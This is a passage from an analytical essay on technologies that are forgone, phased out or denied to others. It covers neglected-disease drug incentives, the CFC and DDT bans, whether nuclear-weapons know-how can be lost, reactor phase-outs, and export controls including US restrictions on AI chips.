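| | Is the option on record? | Is there an identifiable decider? | What reason appears? | What happens when money appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Perhaps only in outsiders' requests | Not for this gap | None | Work starts |
| Deliberate ignorance | Yes, often in internal papers | Yes | Fear of the answer, often unstated | The actor still avoids the question |
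| Suppression | Yes, often with work under way | Yes, and it is not the researcher | Often a pretext | Work starts only where the opponent cannot block it |
| Restraint | Yes | Yes, the actor itself | Harm, principle, law or cost | The actor still declines, unless cost was the reason |

The United States has in effect tested whether money is all that research on neglected diseases lacks. Since 2007, a company that wins US approval for a drug or vaccine against a listed tropical disease has received a voucher that cuts the FDA's review of another product from ten months to six. Companies can sell these vouchers, recently for about $100 million each. If companies had lacked only money, the vouchers should have led to new drugs.

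Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026), in *Priority without progress*, traced all 14 vouchers awarded up to 2024 and found that most rewarded US approval of old treatments. Benznidazole, a drug for the parasitic infection Chagas disease, earned a voucher in 2017, although it had first gone on sale in 1971. Knight Therapeutics assembled existing studies of miltefosine, which India had approved in 2002, and sold the resulting voucher for $125 million, but shortages of the drug continued. According to *The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulatory response*, no voucher had been awarded for 18 of the 27 eligible diseases by January 2023.

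This is probably because the prize was too small and paid for the wrong thing, rather than because companies were refusing the work. Sullivan cites an average of $340 million for the clinical development of one approved drug, or $2.56 billion once failures and the cost of capital are included. He thinks a voucher is worth too little to support anything before mid-to-late phase 2, the second of three rounds of human trials.

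Direct funding has done better. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* (Malan, Lasseur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fexinidazole, which received its official name in 1977 as a general antimicrobial. Doctors can now use it against sleeping sickness because the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) developed it with Sanofi. The same partners developed acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets and which the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered in June 2026. Sanofi joined once others shared the cost, which suggests that the research had been neglected rather than deliberately forgone. The money test is informative only if the money is enough and pays for the missing work itself.

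### Does intent matter?

For a patient, a missing drug is missing whether or not anyone decided against it. So why should a classification depend on intent?

The sociologists answer that setting the agenda is already a choice, and that powerful people make it. Frickel and colleagues borrow the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political theorist Steven Lukes to describe how rules and routines favour some questions so strongly that others never come up for decision. On this view, one would expect to find no record of a decision where power works well, and demanding such a record excuses the people who never needed to make a formal decision. Frickel and colleagues accept that they describe only a tendency, since elites disagree among themselves, funders differ and some research is cheap enough to do without a grant.

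When nobody has decided to forgo research, other people have no decision to enforce or reverse. When Sweden gave up the bomb, other governments could hold it to that commitment and inspectors could verify it. Indira Gandhi could revoke her predecessor's project and later authorise another. Nobody has made a commitment about mycetoma, and there is no order to withdraw, so someone has to begin a programme from nothing. By contrast, the maker of eflornithine, the safer sleeping-sickness drug, had made a decision, so campaigners knew whom to press. Malan and colleagues credit initiatives and campaigns in the 1990s with keeping the drug available.

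The reply goes slightly too far, because writing a rule is also a decision. Somebody wrote Louisiana's air standards as averages, and somebody could rewrite them. But the people who wrote them were deciding how to measure air, and may never have thought about ten-minute peaks. The sociologists therefore seem right to hold them responsible for what the rule left out, though the critics seem right that leaving it out was not restraint.

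Current cuts in health aid show how many deliberate decisions can together produce a gap in research that nobody chose. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts worldwide spending on neglected-disease research at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. The Gates Foundation cut its grants to non-profit developers by nearly a quarter in 2024, and DNDi cut its research spending by 23% in 2025, as Anderson reports. In autumn 2026 Veronika von Messling, a senior German research official, warned non-profit developers that funders could not promise to keep even the good ones going. Each cut can be traced to a decision-maker and a date, but if a new treatment for Chagas disease fails to arrive in the 2030s as a result, it may still be true that nobody decided against it.

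### What an archive could settle

In disputes over missing research, people often agree that the gap exists but disagree about what it means. The sociologist Matthias Gross distinguishes "non-knowledge", which people know they lack and think worth pursuing, from "negative knowledge", which they consider dangerous or not worth having. Campaigners may see a gap as non-knowledge while a funder sees it as negative knowledge. If the funder considered the study and judged it dangerous or not worth doing, the gap is not simply neglect.

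Evidence of why research is missing would be in grant applications, referees' reports, minutes, budget drafts and company project reviews. The first question is whether the institution discussed the study and believed it feasible. If it rejected the proposal because others were better, that points to neglect. If the proposal was strong and affordable, and officials turned it down because of what people might do with the results, that is restraint. A lawyer's memo warning that the findings would create liability suggests deliberate ignorance, and an outside order to stop, or a finished report that somebody withheld, suggests suppression. Files that never mention the study are good evidence of neglect if they are complete, but they prove little if records have been damaged or discarded.

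For medicines, a public register shows where to start looking. A drug needs an international non-proprietary name before its maker can apply for approval, and makers usually request one during the first or early second phase of human trials. Malan and colleagues count 11,453 names proposed by the end of 2022, of which 2,549 belong to substances in approved medicines. Of the nearly 9,000 others, some belong to drugs still in trials and many must belong to drugs that failed, but each belongs to a substance that somebody had the option of developing. The register doesn't record why developers stopped. For fexinidazole, the original developer's files could show whether the drug disappointed in tests, whether managers saw no market for it, or whether anyone there had considered sleeping sickness at all.

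## Withdrawing a technology already in use

Ending a technology that people already use usually leaves a record, such as a dated law or a factory closure. The hard part is carrying out the decision, because people have built plants for the technology, trained to work with it and arranged their habits around it, all of which must be undone or put to another use.

Innovation studies long paid much more attention to how technologies arise than to how they end. Koretsky and Stegmaier argue in *Technologies in Decline* (2023), which they edited with Bruno Turnheim and Harro van Lente, that decline is not simply innovation in reverse. Powerful companies stand to lose from it, as do workers and towns that depend on the old technology, so a government has to deal with those losses as well as set a goal for withdrawal.

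Frédéric Goulet reached a similar view by studying French farmers who gave up ploughing for direct seeding, which puts seed into untilled ground. Goulet and Vinck report in *Beyond withdrawal, rethinking innovation in society* that the people involved put at least as much effort into getting rid of the plough as into introducing the new method, although the change looks like an ordinary case of a new technique spreading. To remove the plough, they presented ploughing as a problem. They drew attention to things already in the field that could do part of its work, such as earthworms, which also loosen soil, and they brought in new equipment and partners to do the rest. Meanwhile, agrochemical firms and the farming profession, anxious about their environmental image, kept the role of the weedkiller glyphosate hidden.

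Goulet and Vinck don't expect to find all of this in every withdrawal. For example, a manufacturer that makes sports equipment lighter by removing parts has nothing to hide. But the glyphosate case is a useful warning that people who do without one thing often use more of another.

### Words for an ending

Researchers use several terms for ending the use of a technology. Koretsky writes about decline, Turnheim about destabilisation and Stegmaier about discontinuation. Daniel Rosenbloom and Adrian Rinscheid, who with Gregory Trencher reviewed 868 publications on the subject, treat phase-out as a policy approach. Martin David uses "exnovation", and Goulet and Vinck prefer "withdrawal". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses several of these terms to ask how a country could permanently dismantle its nuclear weapons industry.

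| Word | What it means | Must anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Production or use of a technology shrinks measurably | No |
| Destabilisation | Pressure on an established system grows until it threatens the system's survival, and those who run it respond | No |
| Discontinuation | The links that hold a system together come apart so far that it loses its character | Not always, though Stegmaier mostly studies how governments organise it |
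| Phase-out | A government or other authority sets out to end, usually in steps, a technology it considers undesirable | Yes |
| Exnovation | People no longer use a technology because someone has deliberately removed its infrastructure | Yes |
| Withdrawal | An innovation that consists mainly in taking something away | Yes |

The last column matters most for restraint. Email took business from the postal services without anybody deciding against letters, so the decline of letters isn't restraint. A phase-out normally is, but it depends on when the decision was made. If a government bans a product after its makers and users have lost interest, the ban may do little more than formalize a decline that had already begun.

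### What has to come apart

Turnheim describes what keeps an established technology in place. Companies have sunk money into plants, and large-scale production has made the product cheap. Engineers and officials have written standards and policies around it, and users have built it into their daily lives. Companies in a strong position can also defend it by using their access to decision-makers, influencing which problems the public discusses, or improving the old technology just enough to make a radical alternative look unnecessary. Turnheim warns against treating all these companies as villains, because some diversify or break with the rest of the industry.

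Ritchie, building on work by Elizabeth Shove and colleagues, sorts the parts of such a system into materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Breaking the links between these parts does not destroy them. A closed factory, a retired engineer and a suspended regulation can all sit unused until someone reconnects them. Koretsky therefore distinguishes weak decline, in which people have stopped making and using a technology but everything else is still in place, from strong decline, in which the materials and the people who knew how to work with them are gone.

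What a withdrawn technology leaves behind can need attention for a long time. Stegmaier calls this work "aftercare", and compares nuclear power, an extreme case because of its waste, with incandescent light bulbs, which need very little. Special uses can also continue after general use ends, as they have for incandescent bulbs and the insecticide DDT.

### CFCs and DDT

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common refrigerants and spray-can propellants when chemists warned in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, works by limiting quantities. Leaving aside some adjustments, such as a deduction for chemicals that a country destroys, each country calculates

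consumption = production + imports − exports

and has to reduce the result on a schedule. The original schedule only froze CFC consumption in rich countries and then halved it by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, as substitutes became available, and rich countries had to stop by the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and the rich countries paid into a fund to help them switch.

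The formula counts only new supply, so households could keep the refrigerators they had. This made the treaty cheaper to obey, but it left large amounts of CFCs in old equipment and insulating foam, from which they continue to leak.

After the deadline, a country could still apply for an essential-use exemption. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no feasible alternative existed. Asthma inhalers were the main example. An exemption covered a fixed quantity for a fixed period, so manufacturers had a reason to keep developing replacements. The United States ended sales of the most common CFC inhalers after 2008.

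Consumption of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 98% since 1990. That figure is based on government reports, which scientists can check against measurements of the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. People still knew how to make CFC-11 and there was still a market for it, but the ban held because others could detect the violation.

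Industry switched partly to hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

Governments chose to restrict DDT, which lasts for years in the environment and builds up in animals' bodies. The Stockholm Convention, adopted in 2001, lists chemicals to eliminate in one annex and chemicals to restrict, including DDT, in another. Countries may make and use DDT against disease-carrying insects such as malaria mosquitoes, in line with World Health Organization guidance, if they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. They must join a public register and report every three years on how much they use. The parties regularly review whether any country still needs DDT, but the original text set no end date.

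South Africa's experience is a good argument for keeping a withdrawal reversible. In 1996 its malaria programme replaced DDT with another type of insecticide. Malaria cases rose to more than 60,000 in 2000, partly because mosquitoes resistant to the new insecticides had spread. The government then went back to DDT, which was possible because other countries still made it and South Africa's own teams were still spraying houses with the replacements.

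The drawback of this flexibility is that it can keep a restricted technology in production. The Montreal exemptions shrank until no one could lawfully make CFCs for inhalers, but India kept producing DDT for disease control after nearly every other country had stopped. As long as a factory is running, a wider return to DDT remains technically easy, and only the rules and people's dislike of the chemical prevent it.

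### Can anyone uninvent the bomb?

A government can close factories and destroy stocks, as states have done with chemical weapons. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons can also be lost, although most people assume that knowledge is permanent. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store, from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly, and that perhaps nobody can. People pass it on mainly by working together. If designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, and nobody does the work for a generation, then even people with a complete archive would have to reinvent much of the skill.

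Part of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing the weapon. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the surprises were in engineering. For example, the staff had to learn how to cast high explosive in precise shapes without cracks or bubbles, because no one had ever needed to do it so exactly.

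MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore. By the late 1980s these designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. They relied on judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust. One of them had tried to write this judgment down in a classified textbook and failed. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and the United States had only about fifty good designers.

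The history of the bomb's spread supports the same conclusion. The Soviet Union set out to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, although it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. Livermore had access to Los Alamos's data, but its first two tests still failed, the first with an explosion too weak to bring down the test tower.

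None of this is conclusive, and MacKenzie and Spinardi list many of the problems themselves. Some designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests when they stressed how much they learned from testing. The Soviet and British programmes had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb, so their length doesn't show how hard the design was. Livermore failed partly because it deliberately tried an unusual material. And when they wrote, in the mid-1990s, the first test in every other country that had held one seemed to have worked, which is awkward for a theory that makes local experience so important. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than its government had told China to expect.)

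According to the more damaging objections, a future bomb-maker would not have to start from nothing. It would know that a bomb can be built, which the Manhattan Project did not. It could recruit people from nuclear power stations or from industries that use shaped explosions. It could also buy equipment that replaces much of the old skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" and now needs a machine and some training. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge would make a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably wouldn't stop it.

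Iraq is the best test of how far a country can get towards a nuclear weapon by buying equipment. Its programme bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, and after some fifteen years it still had no settled weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, but that was not the only obstacle. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed the programme towards enriching uranium, a harder way to get fissile material.

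In the 1960s Livermore tested whether people could design a basic nuclear bomb without learning from those who had already done so. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts took seriously. This is strong evidence that people can design a basic bomb without such teaching, but much weaker evidence that they can make one, since the three never had to cast an explosive or machine plutonium.

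MacKenzie and Spinardi seem right to defend a modest version of uninvention, in which the need for tacit knowledge acts like friction and slows rebuilding. After a long enough break, a country would need considerable time and effort to rebuild its nuclear weapons, especially if it also had to make the uranium or plutonium afresh, and other countries might notice before it finished. The stronger version, in which humanity loses the ability to build the bomb, looks wrong.

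The Common Dreams opinion piece *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* objects that forgetting is irrelevant, because people abandon useless technologies without forgetting them. Its example is Project Orion, a design for a rocket driven by nuclear explosions. This is a fair point about unwanted technologies, but governments that own nuclear weapons mostly want them. If a disarmed state decided to rearm, the time it needed to rebuild its weapons would matter a great deal.

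The United States moved some way toward withdrawing nuclear weapons without intending to. According to Ritchie, after the Cold War senior officials lost interest in the weapons, officers saw less future in nuclear careers, and the laboratories lost expertise. Critics called this structural disarmament. The decline was still weak in Koretsky's terms, and the government then acted to reverse it. It could do so because it had kept a large arsenal and the institutions to maintain it.

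### Closing reactors and reopening them

Civil nuclear power provides the best-documented cases of countries trying to undo a withdrawal. Germany passed a phase-out law in 2002, and in 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by about twelve years on average. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident, the same government reversed itself, shut eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

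In 2010 Germany could abandon its nuclear phase-out with a vote, because the reactors were still running and staffed. A vote now would not bring back their electricity, because the owners have been dismantling the plants. In 2024 EnBW, which had operated five of the reactors, called its dismantling practically irreversible. Germany could still decide to build new reactors, but that would be a new programme with new costs, and the old plants would stay closed.

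Belgium has only partly reversed its nuclear phase-out. A 2003 law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to forty years of operation. The previous government agreed with the operator, Engie, to keep two of the seven reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out law by a large majority. The other five reactors are shut, and the repeal did not oblige Engie to reopen them.

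According to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026), the Belgian government now wants to buy all the country's nuclear plants, both active and shut down, along with their staff and infrastructure, and the prime minister has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover if talks fail. The two sides have since moved the target date for an outline agreement to 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). Even the reactors that never closed cost the state about €27 million in the first six months of their extension, according to BRF's *Verlängerte Laufzeit von Doel 4 und Tihange 3 kostet mehr als sie einbringt*.

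Other countries' bans are in varying condition:

- Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, had closed its last reactors by 1990 and rejected a return in 2011. In October 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to permit one.
- Sweden decided in 1980 to close all its reactors by 2010. In 2010 its parliament voted to allow replacements instead.
- Switzerland has banned new plants since 2018 but lets existing ones run. In August 2025 its government asked parliament to lift the ban.
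- Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. Most voters in a referendum that August favoured bringing the plant back, but too few voted yes for the result to count.
- Austria has prohibited nuclear power since 1978, and Denmark's parliament excluded it from energy planning in 1985.

Opinion among European governments has clearly moved toward nuclear power. By October 2026, 15 of the European Union's 27 members belonged to an alliance that promotes it, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance* (2026). The alliance includes Belgium, Italy and Sweden, but not Germany, Austria or Denmark. Joining requires little commitment, though. Italy is a member and hasn't had a working nuclear power station for more than thirty years.

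### What makes a withdrawal last

Ritchie treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, following an earlier study that measured it by how costly and difficult rearming would be. The same measure works for reactors and insecticides. No withdrawal is completely safe from a country determined to undo it, so the useful question is how long a return would take and what it would cost.

By that measure, a legal ban alone is weak protection, since the next parliament can repeal it. Removing the equipment protects more, especially when the equipment is slow to replace. South Africa's dismantled bombs would be harder to replace than a supply of DDT. Skills disappear more slowly than buildings, and they may survive in a related industry that nobody intended to close. For this reason, Ritchie would extend the far end of his scale to include limits on civil nuclear power, though he doesn't claim disarmament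 requires them.

A good substitute also helps, because it removes the reason to go back to the old product. In South Africa, that reason returned at once when mosquitoes became resistant to the new insecticides. A substitute also gives the people who sell it an interest in keeping the old product out of use.

Beliefs are harder to assess. Ritchie thinks stigma is the strongest protection, and finds it hard to imagine Britain making slavery or chemical warfare respectable again. But a bad reputation does not always last. Critics called nuclear power dangerous and dirty, and many governments now value it as a source of low-carbon electricity, although reactors work much as they did then. Stigma that rests on a comparison with other technologies can fade when the alternatives start to look worse.

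## Restraining oneself and denying technology to others

A country can give up a technology itself, for example by closing its reactors, or keep the technology and deny it to others by refusing to sell reactors. Governments deny technology to others through export controls, and people disagree about whether this counts as restraint.

One view is that restraint can be imposed from outside. Few countries can make enriched uranium or advanced chips, so if those few refuse to sell, other countries go without, even if they want the technology. Someone who mainly wants fewer nuclear-armed states may not care whether a state chose to forgo the weapons or was denied them. The opposing view is that denial is a form of competition rather than restraint. American controls on AI chips give this view plenty of support. PBS News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026)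 describes the chips as central to a race to dominate artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, lists "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" among its aims in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Beijing calls the curbs a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

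A supplier that refuses a sale restrains itself commercially, because it gives up income, but the buyer has not restrained itself. In 1978 France gave up business when it backed out of a contract to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan had seen the option, believed it feasible and wanted to go ahead, and it went on to enrich uranium instead.

A company that the law bars from selling also needs separate treatment. When American law forbids the chip designer Nvidia to sell to a Chinese customer, the government makes the decision and Nvidia loses the revenue. Nvidia would be restraining itself only if it turned down a sale that the law allowed.

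The supplier also restrains only its sales. The United States still makes and uses the chips it won't sell, so its refusal can be both a real sacrifice and a way to stay ahead. A supplier gives better evidence that it is doing more than competing if it accepts some limit on its own use of the technology.

### How a government refuses a sale

Denying a technology to others usually starts with a control list. The American list gives each item a code, and 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. The code and the destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence. Officials judge applications under a separate policy, either presuming refusal or deciding case by case. A government can open or close a market by changing that policy without changing the list. The United States did this in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, when it moved to case-by-case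 review of sales to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Lists of controlled goods can't cover every case, since the same machine tool can make turbine blades or missile parts. Governments therefore also control end uses. An exporter has to find out who the customer is and what it will do with the goods, and may need a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows the item is meant for a forbidden purpose.

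A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this approach to rented computing. A Chinese company that can't import the best chips can still use them remotely in another country's data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the chips among them.

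Re-export rules still apply to goods after the first sale. A chip that goes from the United States to Malaysia and then to China needs permission for the second journey too. Foreign products are normally exempt if they contain only a small share of controlled American parts, up to 25% for most destinations. The November rule has no such exemption, so a server built abroad around a covered chip remains controlled. The rule also applies if an owner who had no part in the original purchase later starts serving forbidden customers. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

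An American rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Showing it to a Chinese colleague in California, for example, counts as an export to China. The rule exempts permanent residents and technology that has already been published.

### Three promises in one treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, combines self-restraint with denying technology to others. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

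- **Not to acquire.** Non-nuclear members promise not to make nuclear weapons, receive them or seek help in making them. They also accept inspections to verify this.
- **Not to assist.** Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear state get them. All members promise to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under inspection.
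- **To disarm.** All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines restraint with denial. Non-nuclear members go without nuclear weapons and, in exchange, keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons by signing, while the United States kept its own but agreed not to supply them to other countries.

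The promise to disarm is weaker than the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors can check that a country has not diverted plutonium, but disarmament has no deadline and nobody inspects it. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that members must conclude disarmament negotiations, not just hold them, but its opinion was not binding. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of decisions in Washington and Moscow. The last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

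India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and governments later set up similar arrangements for other technologies.

| Arrangement | What members agree to deny | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Reactors, fuel, enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and dual-use goods that could help make a bomb | Mainly non-nuclear-weapon states that don't accept inspection of all their nuclear activities; India has had an exemption since 2008 |
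| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, with their main parts, and related technology | In principle anyone, with a strong presumption of refusal for the largest systems |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, from machine tools to electronics | No named country; each member decides which buyers would be destabilising |

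None of these arrangements is a treaty. Members agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws, so one government can approve a sale that another would refuse. Members tell one another about many refusals, which makes it harder for a refused buyer to find another seller. Wassenaar's predecessor, CoCom, which Western allies used to deny goods to the Soviet bloc, was stricter because any member could veto another's sale. Wassenaar has no veto over sales, but adding an item to its lists takes consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. Several Western members have recently put their own controls on quantum computers and chip-making tools instead of waiting for consensus.

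### Does refusing to help work?

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) gives the best statistical support for denial. It found that states that received "sensitive" assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than otherwise similar states that did not. Sensitive assistance means help with designing a weapon, a significant supply of bomb material, or help in building plants to make it. China gave Pakistan a bomb design, for example, and France helped Israel build its plutonium plant.

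Matthew Fuhrmann went further in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). Using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, he found that even peaceful help raised the chance that a country would start a weapons programme, especially if it faced a security threat. India's reactor fits this pattern. Kroenig disputed Fuhrmann's conclusion in a published exchange the next year, arguing that the sensitive transfers were the ones that mattered. Kroenig's finding supports refusing a short list of items, while Fuhrmann's casts doubt on the wisdom of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear help to countries that forgo weapons.

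Both studies estimate the effect of receiving nuclear help, which is only indirect evidence about the effect of refusing it. A government that badly wants a bomb will look harder for help, so some of the apparent effect may come from its motivation. Help alone also isn't enough to produce a bomb. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up its programme in 2003 without coming close to a weapon.

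R. Scott Kemp argues against relying on supply controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He focuses on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium needed for a bomb from the heavier kind. Drawing on past programmes, he argues that many developing countries could make a simple centrifuge without foreign help, because small teams with fairly ordinary workshops have done so before. He concludes that policy should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. Iraq bought Western equipment for years without success, which is consistent with his argument.

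Refusing to supply a machine can still be useful despite Kemp's evidence, because a state that has to develop its own may lose years. But if Kemp is right, controls are least effective against the states that are best at engineering, and they become less effective as ordinary industry improves.

Encryption was harder for the United States to control, because anyone could copy the technology for free. Until 1996 the country classed strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s, companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits, which allow 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations. The full American version of the browser used 128-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number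 of possible keys.

Meanwhile, strong encryption was already available outside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. MIT Press later printed its code as a book, because the export controls did not cover books. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

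The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, since foreigners who downloaded a popular American browser got the weak version unless they knew how to replace it. A foreign government or a careful criminal could find something better. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that many websites would still accept the old export-grade keys, which let attackers break connections that looked secure.

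### One chip and three refusals

Advanced chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's H200s. The United States introduced its controls on exports to China in October 2022 and has mostly tightened them since, though not steadily. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

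The United States also reopened part of the Chinese market. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved customers. The arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, which suggests that security was not the only concern. Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

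By then Beijing was also restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong without its approval, though several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

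Washington's controls are a form of denial, while Beijing's are a form of restraint, though only over imports. China could have had more H200s but chose to take fewer while it pressed ahead with its own AI chips. A company such as ByteDance therefore faces denial by both governments. Nvidia's halt can't be classified until its reason is known, because if Beijing was going to turn the chips away, Nvidia may have had no sale to forgo.

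The United States may soon tighten its chip export policy again. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that in early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One measure would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026). Neither measure was law by 4 December.

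The controls have caused trouble for Chinese developers. Analysts cited by Feng in *Game-changer?* (2026) thought that Beijing let in some H200s to ease a bottleneck in training, which suggests that chips were still scarce almost four years after the controls began. But James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes Chinese-made chips as having cornered the Chinese market by August. This is less impressive because two governments were keeping out Nvidia, the main competitor, but Chinese chipmakers now have customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

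The controls also have not kept China out of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is a short lead for such an elaborate policy, though it might have been even shorter without the controls.

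### What would show that denial caused a delay

The quantity that matters is

delay caused by denial = date reached with denial − date it would have reached without it

and nobody can observe the second date. If a country takes fifteen years to build something after a refusal, some of those years may be due to a small budget or a bad design. The result can even be negative, if the refusal leads a government to pay for an industry it would otherwise have neglected.

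A plan from before the refusal is a good place to start. In 1991 India's space agency signed a contract with a Russian company for rocket engines that burn very cold liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected under the missile regime and imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines but not the technology. India's own version failed in 2010 and first worked in January 2014. The contract is good evidence of what India expected to have, but the twenty-year gap is still an upper limit on the delay. Russian instructors could not have made the engine easy, and the finished engines gave India less reason to hurry. (The case is also a gift to those who see denial as competition, because such fuel is too hard to store to be much use in a missile.)

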